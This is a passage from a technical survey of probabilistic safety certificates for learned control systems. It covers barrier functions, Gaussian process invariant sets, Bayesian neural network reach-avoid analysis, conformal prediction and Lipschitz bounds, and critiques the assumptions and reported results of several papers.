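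*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports results for a seven-joint robot arm carrying 7.5 kg, slightly more than the 6.8 kg in its model. The new controller was safe in 80% of runs, compared with 40% for a safety filter and 30% for ordinary predictive control. Its safety constraint comes from a trained value function, so the 80% is an observed success rate, not a test of a probabilistic certificate. The 80% is also far below the 98% in the car simulation, but it applies to whole runs and the 98% to single steps.

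*FAITH* (2026) applies a learned filter to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot scanned its surroundings with a laser 10 times a second and updated its movements 50 times a second. After a light push, it regained its balance without touching the boxes around it. The paper gives no failure statistics for the hardware tests and states that the controller has no formal safety guarantee because of learning errors and approximations.

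## Can a posterior certify an invariant set directly?

A safety margin protects against every model in a credible set. A designer can instead choose a set of states and compute the posterior probability that it is invariant. The set is invariant under a given model if the state stays inside it, so this probability is the total posterior weight of the models for which that holds.

In the running example with the plan "stay at zero", ignoring noise for now, the next state is (a − 0.5)·x, so the interval |x| ≤ 1 is invariant exactly when a lies between −0.5 and 1.5. After the single measurement from earlier sections, the posterior for a has mean 1.10 and standard deviation 0.19, which puts 98.4% of its weight in that range. A certificate built on the 98% credible interval would still fail, because that interval extends to 1.54, where the state moves outwards. It extends that far because half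 of the 2% it leaves out lies at low values of a, which are harmless.

The 98.4% does not describe how often the state leaves the interval. If a is below 1.5, the state never leaves. If a is 1.6, the state grows by 10% per step and leaves in every run that does not start exactly at zero.

With disturbances of at most 0.3, the interval is invariant only for a between −0.2 and 1.2, and the posterior probability of invariance falls to 70%. With Gaussian noise it falls to zero, because no bounded set is invariant for any a. A direct certificate therefore has to assume that no random disturbances act on the state, or certify a weaker property than invariance.

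### Barrier functions

For nonlinear dynamics, a barrier function turns invariance into an inequality. Let h be a continuous function of the state that is positive inside the set S, zero on its edge and negative outside. (The supermartingale bound in an earlier section used the opposite sign.) With the controller included in f, the set is invariant if

h(f(x)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x) for every x in S

for some constant γ between 0 and 1. This decrease condition lets h lose at most the fraction γ of its value per step, so h can approach zero but never become negative.

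In the running example, h(x) = 1 − x² describes the interval |x| ≤ 1. With c = a − 0.5, the condition becomes γ + (1 − γ − c²)·x² ≥ 0. This holds for all |x| ≤ 1 exactly when |c| ≤ 1, which is the same range of a as before.

### A barrier from noisy outputs

Finding h is harder when f is unknown and the sensors measure only part of the state. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna et al., 2025) solves this problem for polynomial dynamics with unknown coefficients. It allows noise in the measurements but not in the dynamics. The system takes no input, so any controller has to be a fixed part of f.

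The posterior has no formula in this case, so a Metropolis-Hastings sampler draws samples from it. The sampler holds one candidate, consisting of the coefficients and the initial state. It proposes a random change, simulates the whole trajectory with the changed candidate, and computes how probable the recorded measurements would be. With a symmetric proposal, it always accepts a change that raises the product of prior and likelihood, and accepts a change that halves this product half the time. After a rejection, it counts the old candidate again. In the long run, the candidates it visits follow the posterior.

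The paper's pseudocode advances only after an acceptance, so it omits repeated candidates and gives too much weight to the tails. The text describes the step correctly.

The search for h uses sum-of-squares programming. A polynomial that is a sum of squared polynomials can't be negative, and a solver can search for such polynomials by convex optimisation. For every sampled model θ in a training set, Lefringhausen and colleagues require that

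h(f_θ(x)) − (1 − γ)·h(x) − q(x)·r(x) is a sum of squares

Here r is a given polynomial that is non-negative in the allowed region, and q is a sum of squares that the solver chooses. Inside the region q·r is non-negative, so the decrease condition follows, but it may fail elsewhere.

The extra term is needed even in the running example. With γ = 0.5 and a = 1.4, the expression without q is 0.5 − 0.31·x², which is negative beyond |x| = 1.27, so it is not a sum of squares. With q = 0.4 and r = 1 − x², the expression becomes 0.1 + 0.09·x², which is a sum of squares.

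Two more constraints make the set contain a required inner region and end within the allowed outer one. The proof has a gap because h may be positive again beyond the outer region. In discrete time, the state could jump across the negative zone to where h is positive again without violating the decrease condition. The steps in the paper's published example are too short for such a jump.

Lefringhausen and colleagues simulated a FitzHugh–Nagumo model, which describes a firing neuron using two state components. Three coefficients were unknown, and the data were 2,000 noisy measurements of one component. They drew 696 samples to find h and 232 fresh ones to check it. The set had to contain a disc of radius 1 and fit within a disc of radius 3.

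In 50 repetitions of the experiment with new data, the solver found a candidate every time, and 36 candidates passed all 232 checks. All 36 were also valid for the true system. When the samples came from the prior instead of the posterior, the solver found no candidate in any of the 50 runs, so the method depends on learning from the data.

### How many passes are enough

Suppose a fixed candidate set fails to be invariant for a share s of the posterior. The probability that n independent samples all pass the check is (1 − s)ⁿ, which is just under 1% for s = 5% and n = 90. A designer who sees all 90 samples pass can therefore rule out a failure share above 5% with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of unknown coefficients.

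| Failure share ruled out | Confidence | Failures allowed | Samples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 99% | 0 | 90 |
| 5% | 99% | 1 | 130 |
| 5% | 99.9% | 0 | 135 |
| 1% | 99% | 0 | 459 |

Certifying a smaller failure share takes many more checks than raising the confidence does. The extra checks also make it harder for a candidate to pass. A candidate with a failure share of 1% passes all of 90 checks about 40% of the time, but all of 459 checks only 1% of the time.

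By the theorem in the 2025 paper, the set is invariant for the true system with probability at least 95%, with 99.9% confidence. The 95% is a probability under the posterior, and the 99.9% refers to the random draw of samples. The paper derives its figure of 232 samples from a general result on scenario methods, although 135 are enough by direct counting.

The result of 36 out of 36 matches the theory's prediction. If the true system is itself a draw from the posterior, the chance that a candidate passes 232 checks and then fails on the true system is s·(1 − s)²³². This is at most 0.16% for any s, so 50 runs should produce fewer than 0.1 such cases on average.

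Designers will be tempted to try again after a failed check, and each new attempt gives a bad candidate another chance to pass by chance alone. Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, use direct counting, draw fresh samples for each attempt, and divide the permitted error among the attempts. For 99% confidence overall across ten attempts, each attempt needs 99.9%, which requires 135 passes in a row instead of 90. The 2025 paper also allows repeated attempts, but its theorem does not account for them.

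The counting argument requires independent samples, but a Metropolis-Hastings sampler produces a chain in which neighbouring samples are similar. If 90 samples consisted of 45 identical pairs, the confidence would be 90% instead of 99%. Lefringhausen and colleagues discarded 150 samples between consecutive samples they kept, because the correlation had largely faded over that distance. Discarding samples does not help if the chain has missed a whole region of the posterior, since the correlation is computed only from values the chain has visited. The 2026 article suggests running a separate chain for each sample. The samples are then independent, but each chain has to run until its starting point has little effect on the sample, and no rigorous rule gives the required length.

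The assumption of noise-free dynamics is more restrictive because it excludes wind, rough roads and most of the other disturbances in earlier sections. The 2026 article drops this assumption and also allows inputs. Each test sample then consists of a model, a current state and a sequence of future disturbances. The designer simulates the controller on every sample and counts the violations. This works for any control law that uses only past data, including a neural network, provided nobody tuned it on the test samples.

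In exchange, the guarantee covers a fixed number of steps instead of an invariant set, and its probability combines uncertainty about the model with noise in each run. A violation probability of 5% could mean that one model in twenty fails every time, or that every model fails in one run out of twenty.

### An unknown energy function

Knowledge of physics can reduce what has to be learned. Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, consider machines whose designer knows how the parts exchange and lose energy, but not the energy function H itself. Such a port-Hamiltonian system follows

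dx/dt = (J(x) − R(x))·∇H(x) + G(x)·u

where J describes the exchange of energy, R the losses and G the effect of the input. For a mass on a spring, the state consists of position q and momentum p, and H is the kinetic energy p²/(2m) plus the spring energy k·q²/2.

In continuous time the decrease condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −α·h, where α is a positive constant in the simplest case. For the limit q ≥ −1, the input has no immediate effect on the obvious barrier, h = q + 1, because a force changes the momentum first. Leung and Paré therefore subtract a multiple of the kinetic energy T, giving h = q + 1 − T/c with c > 0. The mass now has to slow down as it approaches the limit, and the input affects h directly whenever the mass is moving.

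This barrier contains the unknown energy, so the barrier is uncertain, as is the drift, the part of dx/dt that does not come from the input. A Gaussian process for H provides a credible band for the energy, and the filter uses the lowest value of h within the band. With posterior probability at least 1 − η₁, every state that this pessimistic barrier accepts is safe for the true system. An ellipsoid bounds the drift at each state, and with posterior probability at least 1 − η₂ these ellipsoids contain the true drift everywhere. The filter requires the input to meet the decrease condition for every drift in the ellipsoid.

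If both bounds hold, the state stays safe at all times. By the union bound, both hold with posterior probability at least 1 − η₁ − η₂. Like the 2025 barrier method, this certificate assumes that no noise acts on the state.

Leung and Paré suggest an ellipsoid with squared radius 2·ln(1/η₂) for a single state and extend it to all states with a covering argument. This radius is exact for two state components. For four components, such as the angles and momenta of a two-link robot arm, an ellipsoid meant to hold 95% of the posterior would hold only 80%. A designer should use the chi-squared quantile instead.

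The paper's main experiment simulates a mass of 2 on a spring with stiffness 0.5. The Gaussian process learned H from 25 noisy measurements of the state, and the proposed input was a strong oscillating force chosen to violate the limits on position and energy. The text gives the energy limit as 0.05, but a figure caption gives it as 0.75. Only 0.75 makes sense, because a limit of 0.05 would keep the position within 0.45 of zero, so the position limit would never matter.

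With η₁ = η₂ = 5%, which guarantees safety with 90% probability, the filtered path stayed well inside both limits. With 50% for each, the filter allowed more movement, but the guaranteed probability of safety fell to zero. In repeated trials with 20 measurements, violations became more frequent as the allowed risk rose, and more training data made them rarer. The observed violation rate matched the predicted bound less closely at the low risk levels a safety engineer would choose. The rate also depended more on η₁ than on η₂, a difference the union bound doesn't capture because it weights the two risks equally.

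### Gaussian processes with noise

Griffioen, Devonport and Arcak (2023), in *Probabilistic Invariance for Gaussian Process State Space Models*, allow Gaussian noise and therefore look for probabilistic invariant sets. Their model is

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + g(x(k)) + w(k)

where A includes the feedback and g is an unknown function with a Gaussian process posterior. They bound three quantities with ellipsoids: the posterior mean of g, the deviation of g from that mean, and the noise. A matrix inequality like the one for the model error set then checks whether an ellipsoid of states is robustly invariant within these bounds. The correspondence theorem for linear systems turns the result into a probabilistic invariant set.

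The bounds must hold over the whole state space, including regions far from the data, so the test uses the prior variance everywhere. More data can shrink this part of the set only by changing the fitted kernel.

The resulting set is very conservative. In a simulation of three water tanks, Griffioen and colleagues computed a set at the 50% level. Across 1,000 sampled functions, each simulated for 1,000 seconds, the state was inside the set 99.98% of the time.

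The 2023 bound on the posterior mean does not hold in general. It multiplies each data point's weight by the largest kernel value and adds the products, so weights of opposite sign can cancel. Two distant measurements with equal and opposite residuals would give a bound of zero, although the mean is not zero near either of them. Griffioen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Controlled Invariant Sets for Gaussian Process State Space Models* by using the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

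The 2024 paper also gives a method for designing the feedback. For a fixed probability p and a fixed contraction rate, finding the ellipsoid and the gain together is a convex problem. The algorithm tries a range of contraction rates and uses bisection to find the highest p for which a solution exists. In the running example, where a is known to be 1 and the input has no limit, the gain of −0.5 gives a certificate of 92% for |x| ≤ 1. If the algorithm chooses the gain, the gain approaches −1 and the certificate approaches 98%.

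Griffioen and colleagues tested this on a quadrotor moving in a horizontal plane, with two positions and two velocities as the state. Using 550 data points from a detailed simulator, the method certified a 99.97% probability of staying in the set at each step. The state stayed in the set throughout 99.99% of a million simulated 500-step runs.

For the real quadrotor, they used 436 data points and certified a level of 97.36%. During a 50-second flight, a tracking controller steered toward points outside the set, and the certified feedback took over whenever the quadrotor was about to leave it. The quadrotor stayed inside for all 500 steps, although the certified level would have allowed about 13 violations. However, the theorem covers only the certified feedback used alone, not switching between two controllers.

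The quadrotor results provide little evidence about strongly nonlinear systems. The fitted length scales were all above 490, while positions and velocities could vary by at most 14, so the learned function was almost constant and the model almost linear. The printed kernel and noise values must be standard deviations, although the formulas require variances. If they were variances, the ellipsoid matrix for the simulated quadrotor would need diagonal entries in the thousands, but the largest printed entry is 25.

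Both papers treat the deviation of g from its mean as independent noise at each step, the shortcut that an earlier section criticised. The error is less serious here because a robust set allows for disturbances that all push in the same direction, so correlation over time does not by itself invalidate the result with the Chebyshev bound. But the system may drift towards states where g deviates most from its mean, and a variance computed for a state chosen in advance does not account for that.

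### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) model the dynamics with such networks. They certify the probability that the system reaches a goal region within N steps without entering an unsafe state, a finite-horizon property related to invariance.

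The algorithm divides the states into cells and works backwards from the goal, like the dynamic programming in an earlier section. For each cell, it draws network weights from the posterior and puts a small box around each draw. It then bounds the network's output over all states in the cell and all weights in the box. If every possible next state lies in a cell already certified at level v or higher, the box counts as safe. The cell's level is v times the posterior probability that the weights lie in a safe box times the probability that the noise stays within a cutoff.

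With v = 0.95, safe boxes holding 90% of the posterior, and a 99% cutoff for each of four state components, the level is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.82. The factor of 0.99⁴ (about 0.96) applies at every step, so a starting state that needs ten steps to reach the goal can't be certified above 67%.

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a puck that must move around obstacles, with four state components and two inputs. Certifying a controller over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 logical processor cores. In three obstacle layouts, the learned controllers succeeded in 79% to 82% of simulated runs, but the average certified probability was only 19% to 21%. When the algorithm chose the inputs to maximise the certified probability, the average rose to between 60% and 79%, and the simulated success rate rose to at least 94%. Deeper networks gave weaker certificates at the same computing effort,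 with averages of 81%, 76% and 62% for one, two and three layers.

The certificate also depends on how the designer approximates the posterior. For the learned controllers in one layout, variational inference, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior, gave an average of 40%, compared with 21% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method. Variational inference tends to understate uncertainty, so a worse approximation can make the certificate look stronger.

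As Wicker and colleagues acknowledge, the method redraws the weights at every step, although the real system does not change. The computed safety probability can therefore be too low or too high. Suppose two models are equally likely, one always safe and the other failing with probability 10% at each step. Redrawing the model at every step gives an 8% chance of surviving 50 steps, while the true chance is 50%. In other cases redrawing overstates safety, as in the earlier examples where unknown parameters were treated as noise.

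### Choosing between the routes

The direct methods differ mainly in what they assume about noise. Those that assume noise-free dynamics can certify that the state never leaves a set, while the others certify each step or a finite run. For comparison, the first row shows the linear model with a margin.

| Route | Model class | Measurements | Computing cost | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
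| Wabersich and colleagues | Linear, with Gaussian noise | Full state | Matrix inequality in advance, small convex problem at each step | Limits hold at each step; probability over models and noise |
| Lefringhausen and colleagues, 2025 | Polynomial, no noise in the dynamics | Noisy outputs | About 140,000 sampler steps in the example, then a sum-of-squares program | Set is invariant; probability over models, plus sampling confidence |
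| Lefringhausen and colleagues, 2026 | Known form with unknown parameters, with noise | Inputs and noisy outputs | Sampling of models and past states, then one simulation per test sample | Limits hold over a finite run; probability over models and noise, plus sampling confidence |
| Leung and Paré | Known physical structure with unknown energy, no noise in the dynamics | Noisy states | Gaussian process fit, small convex problem while running | State stays safe at all times; probability over models |
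| Griffioen and colleagues, 2024 | Linear part plus Gaussian process, with noise | Full state | Series of convex problems in advance | State is in the set at each step; probability over models and noise |
| Wicker and colleagues | Bayesian neural network, with Gaussian noise | Full state | Six hours on 90 cores for four state components | Goal reached safely in a finite run; probability over redrawn models and noise |

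The linear model with a margin and the method of Leung and Paré have an advantage when the controller is still learning, because they filter whatever input it computes. The 2025 barrier method and the Bayesian neural network method each certify one fixed controller, so every update requires a new certificate.

A designer can also keep checking a barrier after deployment. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) considers barriers and controllers learned from data, where the barrier condition can appear to hold on the training data but fail elsewhere. As the system runs, the paper's monitor collects any statistical evidence that the observed dynamics no longer support the barrier.

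## When is a posterior probability of safety misleading?

A posterior probability of safety can be misleading if the prior, the form of the model or the noise distribution is wrong. The credible set can then be narrow and still exclude the true system in almost every experiment.

A 98% credible set contains 98% of the posterior probability, given the prior, whereas a 98% confidence set comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 98% of repeated experiments, whatever that value is. Credible sets also capture the true value 98% of the time, but only on average over values drawn from the prior. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) argue that safety guarantees in robust control need confidence sets, because the machine is fixed and only the data are random.

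### A confident but wrong prior

Suppose the prior for a in the running example has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.02, which is as confident as 100 samples would justify, but the true a is 1.1. As before, the states in the data have a mean square of 0.25, so each sample adds a precision of 25 to the prior's 2,500. After N samples the posterior mean is on average

1 + 0.1·25N/(2,500 + 25N)

and the 98% credible interval has a half-width of 2.33/√(2,500 + 25N). The last column shows how often this interval contains 1.1 in repeated experiments:

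| Samples | Average centre | Half-width | Contains the true a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1.020 | 0.042 | less than 0.001% |
| 100 | 1.050 | 0.033 | 4% |
| 400 | 1.080 | 0.021 | 54% |
| 1,600 | 1.094 | 0.011 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 1.099 | 0.005 | 96% |

After 100 samples, the interval is narrower than the one from the data alone, which has a half-width of 0.047 and contains the true value, 1.1, 98% of the time. The wrong prior therefore makes the certificate less reliable even though it looks better. For |x| ≤ 2, the certificate bounds the model error by 0.066, but the actual error reaches 0.1 on average. This is consistent with the definition of a credible set, because its coverage is averaged over the prior, and systems with a value of 1.1, five prior standard deviations from 1, hardly count in that average.

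More data correct the mistake slowly because the interval narrows as its centre moves towards the truth. A wider prior, with a standard deviation of 0.5, avoids the problem and gives 98% coverage after 100 samples. The designer can also compare the prior, 1 ± 0.02, with the estimate from the data, about 1.1 ± 0.02. If the prior were right, a gap this large would occur in about 0.04% of experiments.

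### A wrong model class

More data don't help if the model has the wrong form. Suppose the true system is x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.2·x(k)³ + u(k) + w(k), the designer fits the linear model a·x, and all the data come from x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. At these states the cubic system matches a linear one with a = 1.05, so the posterior concentrates around that value. At x = 1 the linear model then predicts 1.05 instead of 1.2, an error of 0.15.

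With nine samples and a flat prior, the 98% bound on the error at x = 1 is 0.155, just enough to cover the true error. With 100 samples the bound is 0.047, and with 10,000 it is 0.005, about one-thirtieth of the true error. The linear model of the nonlinear car has the same risk.

A test on fresh data from x = ±0.5 would not reveal the problem, since the linear model predicts those states perfectly. The test data have to come from the whole region that the certificate covers. A designer who can't collect such data safely needs a richer model or an explicit allowance for the missing terms.

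### Noise and its tails

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.12 instead of the assumed 0.1, the 98% interval for a contains the true value about 95% of the time. If the noise is correlated in time as in the earlier example, the estimate of a under plain feedback converges to 1.43 instead of 1.

Heavy tails affect the noise set more than the posterior. In the earlier example, the noise is usually zero but jumps by ±0.7 in 2% of steps. After 100 samples, the interval for a still contains the true value about 98% of the time, because the estimate averages over many steps. But each jump puts the error outside |e| ≤ 0.27 for two steps, so the error is outside in about 4% of steps instead of 2%. Each jump also exceeds the whole-run margin of 0.51, and a run of 1,000 steps contains about 20 jumps, so practically every run violates the 99% whole-run certificate.

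Teutsch and colleagues give error bounds for several noise classes, including bounded noise, correlated sub-Gaussian noise and heavier-tailed sub-exponential noise, which suits errors in wind power forecasts. Their error band has one term for parts of the function that the data do not cover and another for noise in the data, and only the noise term depends on the noise class. The designer must still choose the class and its parameters.

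### Guessed kernels and length scales

With a Gaussian process, the designer also has to choose the kernel, the length scale and often the norm bound B. Fiedler and colleagues (2021) tested how much these choices matter. They generated 50 functions on the interval from −1 to 1 and drew 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy measurements for each function. With the correct kernel, their band contained the whole function every time. The factor that multiplies the posterior standard deviation was between 4.2 and 5.0 for allowed failure probabilities from 10% to 0.01%.

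They then gave the model a length scale of 0.5 when the true one was 0.2, which corresponds to smoother functions than the ones tested. For 6 of the 50 functions, the band failed more often than the allowed 1%. At an allowed rate of 0.01%, this happened for 13 functions. These excess failures appeared when they generated the functions from an orthonormal basis, but not when they built them as sums of kernel functions. A coverage study can therefore miss a problem because its test functions are too easy.

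Underestimating the length scale is much less dangerous, but it can still require a larger B. For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, shrinking the length scale can increase the norm of a given function by a factor of up to (true length scale/assumed length scale)^(d/2), and B has to grow with it. Fiedler and colleagues' statement that the guarantee holds without any change is therefore not quite right. In their experiment, with a true length scale of 0.5 and an assumed one of 0.2, this factor is 1.6. For a function of eight variables, halving the length scale can multiply the norm by 16.

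The paper also derives a band that tolerates a wrong kernel if the designer can bound the difference between that kernel and the correct one. This band contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95. A function with a norm of 2, like the example the paper plots, never exceeds 2 in absolute value, so the band is too wide to be useful for control.

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at individual test points. The unknown part of their first simulated system was quadratic, and only a quadratic kernel reached 100% coverage. The squared-exponential kernel reached 34%, and two Matérn kernels, which suit rougher functions, reached 27% and 74.5%. The squared-exponential model looked good by the usual measure,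 explaining 91% of the variance, but its typical error was 0.23, five times the average standard deviation it predicted.

Approximations that make a Gaussian process faster can reduce coverage further. In a separate comparison on this system, the exact process covered 90% of test points, while approximations built on 20, 30 and 40 representative points covered 5%, 15% and 10%. But on a simulated process with three water tanks, the same kind of approximation with 20 or more points covered about 94% and was over 2,000 times faster.

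No simulated run with the safety controller broke a limit, even during three rounds of learning in which the intervals covered only 37% of test points. A clean safety record is therefore weak evidence that the intervals are accurate. The controller checks the worst case within a wider band than the 95% interval, and it may rarely visit the states where the model is least accurate.

Tonini and colleagues' remedy is to inflate the posterior variance until the intervals contain at least 95% of a held-out data set. This corrects the average coverage at states like those in the held-out data, but an invariant set requires a band that contains the whole function at once, and inflating the variance this way does not produce one.

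### Guessed norm bounds

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, studied what happens when a safe learning algorithm uses a guessed band. SafeOpt tunes a controller by trying parameter settings. It fits a Gaussian process to the measured performance and tries only settings classified as safe using the lower edge of the band μ ± β·s and a limit on the function's slope. A valid β depends on the norm bound B. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the valid β with a heuristic, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

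They first checked the band with β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, using the correct kernel and 10,000 data sets per function. The band failed to contain the whole function in 27% of cases. The failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, which suggests that the band failed almost always for some functions and hardly ever for others. Some of these failures probably come from extrapolation, because the measurements lay between 0 and 1 while the check covered −2 to 2. Far from the data the band is ±2, but a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10.

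They then ran the algorithm itself 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The versions with a norm bound had an allowed failure probability of 1%:

| Version | Runs that could not start | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
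| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Slope limit only | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was 0.9%, but one function caused violations in 13.4% of runs. A Bayesian guarantee can hide such a case because it is also an average over possible systems. Choosing a very large B isn't a practical fix, since doubling the correct value stops most runs before they begin.

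Violations also occurred in a further test with the length scale set to four times its true value, but the printed rates conflict. The paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% of runs for the worst function.

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) confirm that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive B. There are many formulas for the norm, but the general ones need exact function values and yield lower bounds, while a certificate needs an upper bound from noisy data.

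*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead learns a deliberate overestimate of the norm from data, with statistical guarantees. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) point out that this approach is limited because existing methods for bounding the norm are either heuristic or have guarantees that hold on average over random functions, not for each function.

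### Drift after the data

All the posteriors so far treat the system as fixed, but real machines wear. Suppose a rises by one millionth per step, or 0.036 per hour at ten steps a second. The posterior gives old samples as much weight as new ones, so after N samples its mean lags behind the current value by N/2 millionths. The half-width of the 98% interval is 0.47/√N. After about 9,500 samples, or 16 minutes, the lag equals the half-width, and from then on the interval usually excludes the current value.

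A designer can discard old samples and add the remaining lag to the bound. In this example, the best window is the latest 6,000 samples, which gives a total bound of 0.009. Calculating the lag requires another assumption, a limit on the drift rate. Tonini and colleagues say their Gaussian process should capture effects such as drifting valve coefficients and leaks, but its standard formulas also assume a fixed function.

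### Repeated updating

A learning controller may compute many credible sets over its lifetime. Each posterior is still a correct summary of belief, however often the designer updates it, but if safety depends on every set containing the true model, the risk grows with the number of sets. With M sets, the probability that at least one fails can be up to M times the probability for a single set. For 50 sets that each have a 98% probability of containing the true model, this bound reaches 100%. If each set used fresh, independent data, the actual probability would be about 64%. Sets that share data tend to fail together, which lowers the probability, but a proof based on the union bound can't use the lower figure.

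The designer can divide the risk among the updates. For 100 planned updates and a total risk of 2%, the factor that multiplies the standard deviation of a rises from 2.33 to 3.72. If there is no limit on the number of updates, Teutsch and colleagues suggest giving update t a fraction 6/(π²·t²) of the risk, because these fractions add up to one. The factor is then 2.51 at the first update and 4.85 at the hundredth.

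### Confidence sets valid at all times

A confidence set can also hold at all sample sizes without an explicit division of risk. One construction starts from the Bayesian calculation itself. Average the likelihood of the data over the prior, and divide by the likelihood under the true a. This ratio starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its current value. By Doob's inequality, which also gave the barrier bound in an earlier section, the probability that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the prior density of the true a divided by its posterior density. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value therefore stays at all times in the set

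{a : posterior density of a ≥ δ × prior density of a}

With the confident wrong prior, 100 samples and δ = 2%, this set typically runs from 1.01 to 1.19, centred on the estimate of 1.1 from the data alone. The wrong prior widens the set but does not invalidate it. With the prior standard deviation of 0.5, the half-width is 0.076, compared with 0.047 for the credible interval. The extra width gives the designer a guarantee that holds for every true a, even if the controller chooses its inputs in response to past data. The guarantee still requires the right model class and noise distribution.

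The corresponding bands for Gaussian processes also need the norm bound B. Older versions were too wide to be practical because they relied on a limit fixed before any data arrived. Fiedler and colleagues' 2021 band uses the data set itself instead. Jagdt and colleagues do the same, and note that such bounds are typically less conservative and that a controller can refine them as new data arrive.

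### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the prior and the noise model with a comparison to past errors. The designer sets aside n transitions, computes the model's prediction error on each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a failure probability δ, the bound is the error with rank (n + 1)·(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 transitions and δ = 2%, this is the second-largest error. Even if the model is wrong, a new error stays within the bound with probability at least 98% if it is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely.

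In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) use this method for robots that plan directly from camera images. A neural network compresses the images into a learned state and predicts how that state changes, and conformal prediction sets the size of the error ellipsoid for a robust controller. They divide the allowed failure probability among the T steps of the plan. A total of 2% over 30 steps requires at least 1,499 calibration transitions. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of transitions and the bound is infinite. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps would require at least 99,999.

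Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a controller, because the controller determines which states the system visits. If it drives closer to the limits than the calibration runs did, its errors may be larger. Nath and colleagues collect calibration data from varied random runs and keep the plans inside a region that the data cover, but they acknowledge that the guarantee still depends on exchangeability.

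The guarantee is also an average over states. If 2% of the calibration transitions come from near the limit, the bound can fail on all of them and still hold 98% of the time.

### Bounds from Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change. If the noise never exceeds E, a measurement y at the point z proves that

f(z̃) ≥ y − E − L·‖z̃ − z‖ for every other point z̃

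In the last row of the SafeOpt table, this rule determines which settings are safe. If a setting has a measured performance of 0.8, the noise is at most 0.1, L is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, then every setting within 0.1 of that setting is safe. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to try next, so a wrong kernel can reduce performance but not safety.

The guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, but it does not cover Gaussian noise, which has no bound E. In the experiment, the noise was bounded, and Fiedler and colleagues obtained L by computing the steepest slope of the true function and adding 10%, which a designer with a real machine can't do.

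*Synthesizing provably invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (Strong, Kashani and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to produce invariant sets. A ball of radius r around a measured state moves into a ball of radius L·r around its measured successor. The algorithm divides the allowed region into boxes and uses this bound to remove those that might leave the remaining set, until nothing changes. The result is provably invariant for noise-free dynamics, but it can be empty if the data are sparse or L is large. Dividing a box in n dimensions creates 2ⁿ smaller ones, which is 64 for a six-variable car model.

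Researchers disagree about whether L is easier to obtain than a prior. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, consider it reasonable to assume that L is known, because many methods estimate it from data. Fiedler and colleagues object that when every trial has to be safe, the measurements used to estimate L have to be safe too, so the estimate comes too late.

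A deterministic bound can also fail when it relies on a heuristic step. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, report that the bounds of their earlier method failed in up to 8.2% of cases. That method had no principled way to divide the Lipschitz constant among the parts of the network. The new method removed these failures and reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1% in a simulation with several vehicles or robots.

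If the form of the model is known, a designer can drop the prior and keep every model that fits the data. Kiani and Lagoa (2025) do this in *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* for dynamics built from known basis functions with noise of at most ε. They compute a set that is invariant under all the remaining models. In the running example with ε = 0.3, 100 samples from x = ±0.5 typically leave an interval of about ±0.1 around the true a, twice as wide as the credible interval. If the noise is Gaussian instead of bounded, at least one of the 100 disturbances exceeds 0.3 in magnitude in 24% of data sets, and the interval then excludes the true value.

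*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) derives the corresponding deterministic band for kernel methods and shows that it is tight, so a narrower band would need stronger assumptions.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that L, E, B and exchangeability are prior knowledge too. Fiedler and colleagues accept part of this. In their 2021 paper, they say that every application has to assume something about the true system. In their 2025 paper, they suggest taking L from physics or detailed simulations and leave it to practitioners to judge each case.

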